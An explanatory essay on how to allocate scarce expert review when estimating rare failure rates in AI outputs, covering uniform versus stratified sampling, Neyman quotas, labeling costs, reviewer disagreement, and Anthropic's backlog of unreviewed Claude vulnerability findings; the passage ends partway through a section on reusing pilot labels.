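# Allocating scarce expert review across AI outputs when failures are rare

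## Why rare failures need so many expert labels

Language models write code, laboratory protocols and technical advice faster than specialists can read them. To estimate how often a model goes badly wrong, evaluators therefore have experts judge a sample of its outputs and infer how many failures the rest contain. Survey statisticians worked out most of the theory for this in the twentieth century, and social media companies now use it to estimate how much forbidden content their users see. Rare failures are hard to estimate because a sample may contain none of them. A security engineer can read three hundred code changes and find nothing wrong, even if the model writes an exploitable flaw in three of every thousand changes.

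The pool is the finite set of outputs that evaluators choose from, such as all the code changes a model wrote in a month. A failure is an output that a qualified expert, following a written standard, would judge unacceptable, such as a change that lets an attacker take over a server. An expert label is a specialist's verdict on one output, such as whether a code change is exploitable. Sampling calculations usually treat the label as correct, although reviewers make mistakes. Meta, which estimates the frequency of forbidden posts on Facebook and Instagram from samples that people label by hand, sometimes has two people review the same sample and a third settle any disagreement.

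Evaluators usually also have a risk score for every output, a number that is easy to compute and tends to be higher for failures. A program that scans code for suspicious patterns could supply one. The score helps them decide what to review, but it is a poor substitute for the expert when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing company Pinterest runs daily and explains the problem. If 0.1% of items break a rule and an automatic judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the flagged items are harmless, and the measured rate is nearly double the true rate.

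An estimator is a rule that turns labels into an estimated rate. Its bias is the gap between its average estimate over repeated samples and the true rate. An estimator that averages 0.2% when the true rate is 0.3% has a bias of −0.1 percentage points. Its variance measures how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. If ten teams each drew their own sample from the same pool and their estimates ranged from 0% to 0.6%, the variance would be large. The standard error is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the rate, so an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1 points is typically off by about 0.1 points. Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance. An estimator with a bias of −0.1 points and a standard error of 0.1 points has a mean squared error of 0.02, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.14 points.

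### Which failure rate

"Failure rate" can mean several quantities. The narrowest is the share of failures in the pool, which an expert could determine exactly by reading every output.

The model's underlying failure rate is a little harder to estimate than the pool's, because the pool is only one sample of what the model might have written in response to the same prompts. Suppose experts read all of a 100,000-output pool and find 300 failures. They know the pool's rate exactly, but their estimate of the model's underlying rate still has a standard error of about 6% of its value. Research on rare failures of language models mostly tries to estimate this underlying rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) studies it because a failure too rare to turn up in testing can still matter once a model answers enough requests.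 *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates something narrower, the chance that one fixed prompt leads to a failure, across all the continuations the model might write.

Either number may differ from the rate in live use, which depends on what users ask for. Testers may request small self-contained functions while customers request changes to payment systems. Labeling more of the testers' pool won't close that gap, so the pool has to come from real traffic. Even then, someone has to choose which traffic to include. Meta's measurement, for example, covers parts of its services that account for more than 90% of views and leaves out private conversations.

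Evaluators may also want to weight each failure by how many people it reaches. Meta does so because people may see a violating post a million times or not at all, and Google's *Transparency Report* gives a similar figure for YouTube, the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. Dobi and colleagues write the quantity as

θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of times users saw item j and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. For code, C might be the number of machines that run a change. If 0.3% of changes are exploitable but those changes reach, on average, half as many machines as the sound ones, the exposure-weighted rate is about 0.15%.

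Weighting failures by harm instead of exposure gives a severity-weighted rate, which can be much harder to estimate than a plain count. Suppose a pool of 100,000 outputs contains 300 failures, of which 290 each do one unit of damage and ten each do 100 units. Those ten account for 78% of the damage, but a random sample of 1,000 outputs has roughly a 10% chance of containing at least one of them.

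### How many labels a uniform sample takes

The simplest design gives every output the same chance of review. Write p for the failure rate and n for the number of labels, and score each label 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of the labels is an unbiased estimate of p. A single label differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

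Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n, and the standard error is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n).

On its own this number looks reassuringly small when p is small. An estimate of zero is never more than 0.3 percentage points from a true rate of 0.3%, and yet it is useless to anyone who needs to know whether failures happen at all. The literature on rare-event simulation measures error as a fraction of the true rate for this reason, and *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) contains the argument in full: with a tiny p, plain sampling most likely returns exactly zero unless n is enormous. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error, r = √((1 − p)/(np)). Solving for n gives

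n = (1 − p) / (p r²).

With simple random sampling, estimating a failure rate of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.01), or 99,900 labels. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, describes the relative standard error of a single draw, √((1 − p)/p), where p is the failure rate, as the quantity that "blows up the required sample size when p is tiny".

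| True failure rate | Labels for r = 50% | Labels for r = 20% | Labels for r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 | 2,475 | 9,900 |
| 0.3% | 1,329 | 8,308 | 33,233 |
| 0.1% | 3,996 | 24,975 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 39,996 | 249,975 | 999,900 |

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, and the formula reduces to np ≈ 1/r², where np is the number of failures reviewers can expect to find. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures they find. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, 20% requires 25, and 50% requires four.

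"Known to within 10%" has two common readings, and one requires nearly four times as many labels as the other. In the table, it means that one standard error equals 10% of the true rate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) uses a stricter standard, under which the estimate should have a 95% probability of falling within the stated margin of the truth, so the margin must cover 1.96 standard errors. By their calculation, a 0.1% rate takes 383,762 labels for a margin of 10% and 95,941 for a margin of 20%.

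At still lower rates, human review becomes impractical. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million samples. The paper uses arithmetic problems with known answers, so the expense is running the model. When only a biologist or a security engineer can judge an output, each sample also takes a specialist's time. The paper also cites OpenAI's safety tests of an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which broke the rules in 0.0559% of cases, or more than 500 times per million queries. Measuring a rate that low to a 10% relative standard error would take roughly 179,000 labels.

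The formula assumes that the pool is far larger than the sample. When it isn't, reviewers who never read the same output twice need only about n / (1 + n/N) labels for a pool of N outputs. With N = 100,000 and a failure rate of 0.1%, this reduces the requirement from 99,900 labels to about 50,000. The saving applies only when estimating the failure rate in the pool, and estimating the rate of the process that generated it still takes all n labels.

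### A pool of 100,000 code changes

Suppose a model has written 100,000 code changes, of which 300 are exploitable, a failure rate of 0.3%. Nobody knows in advance which changes are exploitable. The budget allows 1,000 expert labels, 1% of the pool. A risk score sorts the changes into High, Medium and Low groups, called strata.

| Stratum | Outputs | Failures | Failure rate | Expected labels in a uniform sample of 1,000 | Expected failures found |
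|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 90 | 0.9 |
| Low | 90,000 | 10 | 0.011% | 900 | 0.1 |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 3.0 |

The score separates failures well, putting two thirds of them into 1% of the pool. A change in Low has only a 1 in 9,000 chance of being exploitable. A uniform sample doesn't use the score, so on average 900 of the 1,000 labels go to Low, where the experts can expect to find only 0.1 failures in total.

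If experts review a random sample of 1,000 outputs with a true failure rate of 0.3%, they find about three failures on average. The relative standard error is √(0.997/3), or 58%, which is 0.17 percentage points. The chance of finding no failures is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and even then the experts could rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate much above 0.3%. In about 20% of samples they find at most one failure and report 0.1% or less, no more than a third of the true rate. In about 8% they find six or more and report at least double the true rate. Two teams with the same budget and standards could easily publish rates that differ fivefold without either making a mistake.

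To bring the relative standard error down to 10%, the team would need about 33,000 labels, or 25,000 after correcting for the finite pool, which is at least 25 times the budget. Uniform sampling remains unbiased, but its variance is high when defects are rare and the labelling budget is limited, as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also notes.

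### Reviewing only the highest scores

Spending all 1,000 labels on High would find 200 exploitable changes, where the uniform sample found three. That is an excellent use of the experts' time if the aim is to fix bugs, but it gives a misleading estimate of the pool's failure rate. The raw failure rate among reviewed changes would be 20%, which is correct for High but about 67 times the true rate for the pool.

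Dividing the 200 failures by the whole pool of 100,000 gives 0.2%, which is a third below the true rate of 0.3% because it leaves out the 90 failures in Medium and the 10 in Low.

The shortcut has a lower mean squared error than the uniform sample here, 0.01 squared percentage points against 0.03. Its error is always −0.1 percentage points, with no variance, because anyone who repeats the exercise reads the same 1,000 changes. An evaluator who knew that the unread strata held only 100 failures would be right to prefer the shortcut.

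But reviewers who have read only High can't know that. Suppose the scoring program overlooks one kind of flaw, and Low holds 900 exploitable changes instead of the ten in the table. The pool's true rate is then 1.19%, but the review of High still gives an estimate of 0.2%. A uniform sample of the same size would contain about twelve failures, enough to reveal the problem. The 200 failures in High prove that the pool's rate is at least 0.2%, but a claim that a model is safe needs an upper bound on the rate.

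Medical researchers use the term partial verification bias for a closely related error, in which doctors check the patients a test flags more often than those it clears and the analysis ignores the difference. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), which studies algorithms that identify patients from electronic health records, simulated 162 scenarios and found substantial bias when analysts made this error. The estimated share of flagged patients who truly had the condition was still correct, because reviewers had checked every flagged patient. The 20% in High is likewise correct.

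In a larger example, from content moderation, Wei and colleagues built a keyword filter and ran it over 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. Someone who read only the removed comments would learn the 58% figure but nothing about the roughly 67,000 toxic comments the filter missed. It had caught only a third of the total. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were correct, was still nearly 95%, because most comments are harmless and leaving them up counts as correct. Facebook (2021) acknowledged a similar gap in its own statistics. Of the hate speech it removed, its systems were by then finding over 97% before any user complained, but that figure did not show what the company was missing.

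Somebody therefore has to read outputs scored as safe. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) analyzes AI-labelled data, using whether job postings offer remote work as its test case. The remote postings that the label missed accounted for all of the bias, and the paper advises that analysts can skip almost anything except reading the unflagged records once.

Such a check can take fairly little reviewing. *TensorBound* (2026) studied one type of fault in the software that compiles and runs AI models. An initial filter kept 780 bug reports from a large collection and excluded 6,729, and human reviewers confirmed the fault in 264 of the 780. The researchers also reviewed 600 of the excluded reports and found four more cases. Each of those 600 represents about eleven excluded reports, so the four cases imply that the filter missed about 45. An estimate based on only four cases is imprecise, as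 the 1/r² rule would predict, and the 95% interval runs from 14 to 111. Even if the filter missed 111 cases, it kept 70% of the true ones, which the researchers could not have learned by reviewing only the 780 reports it kept.

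## What an expert review costs in biology and code security

The team in the running example could afford 1,000 expert labels. What those labels cost in money depends on more than a specialist's hourly rate. A simple formula for the average cost of one label is

c = w(kt + dh + fs) + F/n

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Pay per hour | $100 |
| k | Experts who read each output | 2 |
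| t | Time for one reading | 20 minutes |
| d | Share of outputs on which the readers disagree | 10% |
| h | Time another expert needs to settle a disagreement | 30 minutes |
| f | Share of reviewed outputs that are failures | 0.3% |
| s | Extra time to confirm a failure | 8 hours |
| F | Fixed cost of recruiting, vetting and training the experts | $10,000 |
| n | Number of labels | 1,000 |

With these invented but plausible values, labeling a uniform sample of 1,000 code changes costs about $84,000, or $84 a label. About $67 of each $84 pays two people to read changes that are nearly always fine.

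The total cost is much higher, about $242,000, if the experts read only the High stratum. In that stratum f is 20%, and spending eight extra hours on each of the 200 real failures adds $160 to the average cost of a label. A label in High costs roughly three times as much as one in Low, which is a reason to adjust the quotas for cost.

Medicine has a well-documented value for t. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 scoring guides for AI-written clinical documentation. Each guide took an average of 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The work took five months, so the average clinician spent about two hours a week on it. A team that needs 700 hours of specialist time may therefore wait months for it, even if it can pay.

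Fixed costs add more to the cost of each label when a review is small. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a study outside both biology and security, itemizes its spending on human evaluation. Expert calibration took 40 hours and cost $2,500, reviewer training took 15 hours and cost $1,500, and the main round of labeling took 163 hours and cost $6,528. Calibration and training made up 38% of the $10,528 total. That $4,000 would add $4 to the cost of each label in a review of 1,000 labels, but $40 in a review of 100.

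### Grading laboratory protocols

In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, June 2025), RAND, a US nonprofit research organization, tested what 11 language models know about dangerous biology. The models answered questions and wrote protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. The procedures were common ones that someone could also use to make stand-ins for biological threats. RAND described expert grading of such answers as costly and time-intensive, so the team built an autograder, a language model that scores each answer against the experts' rubric.

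The rubrics help explain the expense. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, describes 48 questions and answers from the earlier work. Each question has its own rubric of one to 22 points that a good answer should contain, and three biologists with doctorates graded every answer. RAND has not published the questions or rubrics because they could help someone do harm. The same risk rules out using ordinary crowdworking sites and adds vetting to the fixed cost.

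According to RAND's summary of the 2025 study, the autograder reached parity with the experts, but the finding is preliminary and needs a more rigorous test. The summary gives no figure for the agreement, but Dev and colleagues measured it for autograders they built themselves. They treated the average of the three biologists' scores as correct and measured other graders' errors as a share of the scoring scale. Their best autograder, which put the whole rubric into one request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had an average error of 0.120, or about 1.2 points on a ten-point rubric. The average error was 0.187 for three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the autograder's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with 48 answers.

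A developer should be careful about relying on that result when failures are rare. All 48 answers came from one small model, Mistral-7B, and the score measures how complete an answer is. An autograder could come within 12% of the scale on average and still miss the one protocol in a thousand that would work as a weapon. Dev and colleagues also do not report how far the three biologists differed from one another. The autograder was as good as an expert if a typical biologist was also 0.12 away from the group's average, but much worse if the biologists nearly always agreed.

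The study also gives hours and pay for the research assistants but not for the biologists. Each assistant spent about four hours on the 48 answers, or five minutes an answer, at $60 an hour. If the biologists worked at the same speed, three gradings took 15 minutes of expert time per label. At $100 an hour, that is $25 a label, and 1,000 labels would take 250 hours. Experts might well be slower, since they can see problems that an assistant would miss. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, although they were answering the questions, not grading answers.

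Some evaluators save expert time by having experts check only some of the outputs an autograder has scored. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well AI systems repair faulty laboratory protocols, sent 30% of the repair responses to experts. Two experts scored each one without knowing which model had written it or what score the automatic judge had given. The eight experts had three to five years of biological research or laboratory experience. With the same 30% sample and two experts per response, 2,000 responses would take 1,200 expert readings, or 400 hours at 20 minutes each.

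*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state whether they validated an autograder against human experts and, if so, the number of experts and their qualifications. Its minimum requirements don't include the experts' hours or pay, so a developer can meet them without giving other evaluators enough information to estimate what a similar review would cost.

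### When the experts disagree

The formula includes a second reader and an adjudicator because specialists often reach different verdicts on the same text. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had three experts answer multiple-choice questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With only three raters, a single odd answer moves alpha a lot, as the paper notes, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

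Experts can disagree by more than the effect they are measuring. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two biomedical experts scored analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents, some of which had extra task-specific instructions. The instructions appeared to raise quality by 0.39 points, while the two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average. The sample was small, and the paper presents its findings as exploratory.

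Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that even human experts can "no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance" in biology. Their evidence is indirect. Novices using language models beat experts on three of four benchmarks, and the models alone often beat those novices. But the experts were answering questions rather than judging answers, and recognizing a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one. Still, the result suggests that an expert label on a difficult protocol may be wrong more often than the sampling formulas assume.

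Experts' false alarms inflate the measured failure rate when failures are rare, just as an automatic judge's do. Suppose a security engineer catches 80% of exploitable code changes and wrongly flags one sound change in 200. In a random sample of 1,000 changes with three real failures, the engineer flags, on average, about 2.4 of the failures and five sound changes. The measured rate is 0.74%, about two and a half times the true rate of 0.3%.

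Finding missed failures takes much more work than removing false alarms. A colleague can remove the false alarms by carefully rechecking the seven or eight flagged changes, which might take a day or two. Finding the missed failures means reading all 1,000 changes again, which doubles the reading time. If the second reader also catches 80% of failures, and the two readers' misses are independent, together they catch 96%. A team without time for a full second reading should at least have a second expert read a random sample of the unflagged changes, to estimate how many failures the first reader missed.

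### Triage at Anthropic

Security reviewers can settle many arguments by running an exploit to see whether it works, but checking still takes long enough that it now limits one of the largest bug-finding programs. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. On a dashboard where it publishes a running count, Anthropic (2026) says that human triage and review limit how many flaws it can disclose. The table compares the count for 2 November with the one for 22 May, as reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

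| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Between the two dates, the six outside firms together reviewed about 27 candidates a day, while Claude produced about 91. The number without an outside review grew from about 21,000 to 31,600. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review them all, even if Claude produced no more.

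For each candidate, a reviewer first reproduces the problem Claude described, then decides whether it is a genuine security flaw and how severe it is. If the flaw is real, the reviewer also checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers, according to Anthropic's May update on the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers do this extra work for almost every candidate, since 94% of those reviewed are real, but would rarely need to in a random sample of ordinary code changes. Anthropic does not publish hours per finding or the firms' fees, so there is still no public figure for this part of the formula.

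The time an expert needs to review a security finding depends partly on the evidence that comes with it. Cloudflare, a major internet infrastructure company, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that models tend to hedge, and that vague findings, each of which takes someone time to dismiss, far outnumber solid ones. A finding that comes with a working demonstration of the attack takes much less time to judge, and Mythos Preview produced such demonstrations more often than earlier models. Cloudflare also has a second model try to disprove each finding before it reaches the review queue.

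A flaw's severity is harder to settle than its existence, because severity depends on how people use the software. Help Net Security reports that Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. For a flaw in the storage program MinIO, Mythos chose critical, an outside firm chose high and the maintainers settled on medium, though both the firm and the maintainers had examined it. A study of "severe" failures needs a written rule for severity, or its failure rate will depend on who rates them.

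The shortage of reviewers leaves maintainers, many of them volunteers, to weed out false findings themselves. Of the 5,087 reports they had received by November, 3,225 came without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings. Findings can also become outdated while they wait for review. VulnCheck, a security company that analyzed Anthropic's public ledger, counted 18 flaws that someone had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

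### Estimating from the reviewed findings

Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidate vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. Reviewers examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical. In May Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

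Reviewers had already confirmed 1,094 of these, so the estimate depends on the 4,450 that nobody had reviewed. It assumes that an unreviewed finding is as likely to hold up as a reviewed one. Random selection would have justified that assumption, but the May post doesn't explain how Anthropic chose which findings to review first. The program prioritizes severe findings. The model had rated about nine in ten of the findings reviewed by May as high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. Echo, a software security company cited by Help Net Security, also thinks the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample.

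The estimate could be biased if reviewers favored some high or critical findings over others, for instance by starting with critical ratings or with findings that came with a working attack. Putting severe findings first would not bias it by itself, because it covers only findings rated high or critical. If the unreviewed findings held up half as often as the reviewed ones, the total would be about 2,500. If 80% of them held up, it would be about 4,650. Had the 1,752 been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 120 findings either way. The uncertainty from selection is therefore many times larger than the sampling error, and reviewing another thousand findings in the same order would not remove it. Reviewing 200 chosen at random from the remaining 4,450 would estimate the share of those 4,450 that hold up, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

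In the November figures, about 96% of the roughly 4,500 findings that the firms reviewed after 22 May were real, so the later findings were no worse than the earlier ones in that respect. But we can't tell from this whether the 62.4% held, because many of the later findings came from new searches and the 96% covers all severities.

The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude rated high or critical deserved one of those ratings, but this figure can't replace May's 62.4% because of how the findings were selected. The comparison includes only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe findings, so a finding that a firm downgrades to medium is less likely to be included. The comparison also leaves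 out false findings, which the May figure counted.

The 94.2% is based on Anthropic's definition of a real vulnerability, which includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. It is a fair measure of how often Claude describes a flaw that exists, but the share that maintainers would consider worth fixing is probably lower.

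The failure measured in these reviews is a false finding, whereas in the running example it is an exploitable change. False findings aren't very rare. They made up 9.4% of the severe-rated findings reviewed by May and 5.8% of all findings reviewed by November. At 5.8%, a random sample of about 1,600 findings is enough to estimate the rate with a relative standard error of 10%, about a twentieth of the sample needed for exploitable changes. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, so they had plenty of labels for estimating the rate of false findings.

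These reviews can't show how many vulnerabilities Claude missed, because reviewers see only what the model flagged, like the experts who read only the High stratum. Measuring misses means sending experts into code where the model reported nothing. That takes far more expert time per label, because they have no suspected flaw to reproduce and must search for one with no obvious point at which to stop. There may be many missed vulnerabilities to find. Cloudflare estimates that one session of a coding agent usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository, so the company runs many narrow searches in parallel and sends poorly covered areas back for another pass.

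## Stratified sampling: grouping outputs by a risk score and setting quotas

In stratified sampling, the risk score helps determine how many outputs experts read from each part of the pool, but only the experts' labels enter the estimate. A team could use this method to measure how often a model writes exploitable code.

1. Compute a risk score for every output in the pool.
2. Sort the outputs by score and cut the list into strata, so that each output belongs to exactly one.
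3. Fix a quota for each stratum before any expert reads anything.
4. Within each stratum, draw that many outputs at random and send them to the experts.
5. Calculate the share of failures among the reviewed outputs in each stratum, multiply it by the stratum's share of the pool, and add up the results.

In symbols, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

where Wₕ is stratum h's share of the pool and p̂ₕ is the failure rate among the outputs that experts reviewed there.

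In the running example, High, Medium and Low hold 1%, 9% and 90% of the 100,000 code changes. Suppose experts review 178, 399 and 423 changes from the three strata and find 36, 4 and 0 failures. The estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 36/178 + 0.09 × 4/399 + 0.90 × 0/423, or 0.29%, close to the true 0.3%. The raw share of failures among the 1,000 reviewed changes is 4%, about 13 times too high, because the experts review a much larger fraction of High than of the other strata. Multiplying each stratum's failure rate by its share of the pool corrects for this by weighting each reviewed change by the number of changes it represents, which is about 5.6 in High, 23 in Medium and 213 in Low.

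### Why a poor score doesn't bias the estimate

Write pₕ for the true failure rate in stratum h, and E[ ] for the average over repeated samples. Then

E[p̂ₕ] = pₕ, because every output in a stratum has the same chance of review, and

E[p̂] = Σ Wₕ pₕ = p, because the failures in the strata add up to the failures in the pool.

The argument holds for any risk score. If the scoring program had sorted the changes at random, all three strata would have failure rates near 0.3%, and the estimate would still average 0.3%. Wei and colleagues make the same point about the classifiers that social media companies could use to form strata. A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because a person still judges each sampled item.

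However, the loss of precision can be large. With a random score and quotas of 178, 399 and 423, the relative standard error would be about 80%, compared with 58% for a uniform sample of the same size. Most of the pool would be in the Low stratum, where each label represents 213 changes.

The argument also requires at least one label from every stratum, which is why reading only the High stratum gave a biased answer. And it requires that the quotas not depend on labels that later enter the estimate, a condition a team can easily break when it runs a pilot.

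### Proportional and Neyman quotas

The variance of the stratified estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² Sₕ² (1/nₕ − 1/Nₕ)

where nₕ is the quota, Nₕ is the number of outputs in the stratum, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of the labels there, which is very nearly √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). The 1/Nₕ term is the saving from never reading the same output twice. It lowers the standard errors in this example by less than a percentage point, so the figures below leave it out.

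Proportional quotas give each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the pool. Neyman quotas, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, are proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ, the stratum's share of the pool times its standard deviation. One more label in a stratum that has nₕ labels reduces the variance of the estimate by about Wₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there improves the estimate. Neyman quotas make WₕSₕ/nₕ the same in every stratum, so no such move helps.

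| Stratum | Share W | Failure rate | Standard deviation S | W × S | Proportional quota | Neyman quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01 | 20% | 0.400 | 0.0040 | 10 | 178 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 1% | 0.099 | 0.0090 | 90 | 399 |
| Low | 0.90 | 0.011% | 0.011 | 0.0095 | 900 | 423 |

In this example, proportional quotas reduce the relative standard error only slightly, from 58% for a uniform sample to 54%. The experts still read only ten changes in High, where two thirds of the failures are, so finding one more or one fewer failure there shifts the estimate by 0.1 percentage points, a third of the true rate.

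Neyman quotas reduce the relative standard error to 24%. The variance is about six times lower than with uniform sampling, which would need roughly 5,900 labels to match it. A relative standard error of 10% would still take about 4,300 labels after allowing for the finite pool, compared with 25,000 for uniform sampling.

An equal split, with a third of the labels in each stratum, does almost as well as Neyman quotas here. Its relative standard error is 25%, and it doesn't require knowing any failure rates. It works because the largest of the three values of W × S is only 2.4 times the smallest. A team that makes its riskier strata much smaller can therefore get most of the benefit with an equal split.

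The position of the cuts matters too, and when failures are rare, the top stratum should be small. Wei and colleagues recommend strata of equal size over strata that cover equal ranges of the score, because equal sizes gave more precise estimates in their simulation on news-site comments. But 4.1% of the comments they sampled from were toxic, more than ten times the failure rate in the code example. Cutting the 100,000 changes into ten equal groups would put all of High and Medium into the top group, mixing the 20% stratum with the 1% stratum. The best possible quotas would then give a relative standard error of about 28%.

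### Adjusting for the cost of a label

If labels cost more in some strata than in others, the team should compare the reduction in variance per dollar, which makes each stratum's quota proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ / √cₕ, where cₕ is the cost of one label in stratum h.

Suppose a label in High takes four times as much expert time as one in Medium or Low, because most of the time-consuming confirmations happen there, and the budget allows 1,000 of the quicker labels. The plain Neyman ratio would give quotas of about 116 for High, 260 for Medium and 275 for Low, with a relative standard error of 29%. Dividing High's figure in that ratio by two, the square root of four, and rescaling to the same budget changes the quotas to about 76, 339 and 359. The relative standard error falls to 28%, and the variance falls by about a tenth. With the threefold difference estimated earlier for code review, the variance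 falls by only about 6%.

The adjustment is easy to make, but it's a refinement. An error in the failure rates can cost a good deal more.

### Choosing quotas without knowing the failure rates

Neyman quotas depend on each stratum's failure rate, which the review is meant to estimate. The team can use results from an earlier round, make an educated guess, or spend part of the budget on a pilot, a small first sample used only to set the quotas for the rest.

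The guessed failure rates can be far off without adding much error, because each quota depends on the square root of the rate. Suppose the team guesses that 0.1% of the changes in Low are exploitable, nine times the true figure, and guesses the other two rates correctly. The quotas become 97, 216 and 687, and the relative standard error rises from 24% to 27%. A guess of 0.001% for Low, eleven times too small, gives 28%. Guessing too low is riskier than the 28% suggests, because it leaves only 180 labels for nine tenths of the pool. The estimate would be very imprecise if Low turned out to be worse than expected, so it's safer to guess high.

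A small pilot gives the team almost no information about a stratum where failures are rare. With 50 pilot labels in each of the three strata, the experts would find no failures in Medium about 60% of the time and none in Low more than 99% of the time. A stratum with no pilot failures has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so using that estimate directly would set its quota to zero.

Wei and colleagues avoid zero quotas by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot results, but when failures are rare, the imaginary violation can outweigh the real evidence. If the 50 labels in Medium and the 50 in Low contain no failures, the adjusted rate for both is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. The two strata then divide the remaining labels according to size. The final quotas are about 50, 86 and 864, and the relative standard error is 39%, much worse than with an equal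 split.

In their own simulations, pilots worked well because violations were more common. To estimate the 4.1% toxicity rate, the best stratified designs they tried needed about half as many labels as a random sample, though the worst saved none. They also found that rarer violations required larger pilots, and that adding strata didn't help because each one then had fewer pilot labels. For comments on six Reddit forums, where between 1.5% and 7% were personal attacks, they calculated from 400 pilot labels per forum that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. Their classifier was trained on a different forum, so its scores were useful even on unfamiliar material.

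Economists have studied the same problem in experiments, where the two strata are the people who receive a treatment and the people who don't. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that quotas estimated from a small pilot can be worse than an equal split. With a pilot of 20 people and bell-shaped outcomes, the estimated quotas are worse whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range narrows to 0.81 to 1.23. The estimated quotas are even less reliable when outcomes occasionally take extreme values. A label that is nearly always 0 and very occasionally 1 is an extreme case, so the warning applies strongly to strata like Low. Cai and Rafi suggest moving the estimated quotas partway back toward an equal split.

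When failures are rare, a sensible plan is to start with quotas based on failure rates from earlier reviews, or with equal quotas across strata of very unequal size, and to set a minimum quota for the largest stratum. That minimum has to be high enough to be informative. Two labels are enough to compute a standard deviation, but the team learns almost nothing about a stratum of 90,000 code changes from two clean ones.

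### What goes wrong when pilot labels are reused

A team can include pilot labels in the final estimate by averaging all the labels in each stratum, provided it fixed the quotas in advance. If it used the pilot results to set the quotas, that average is biased.

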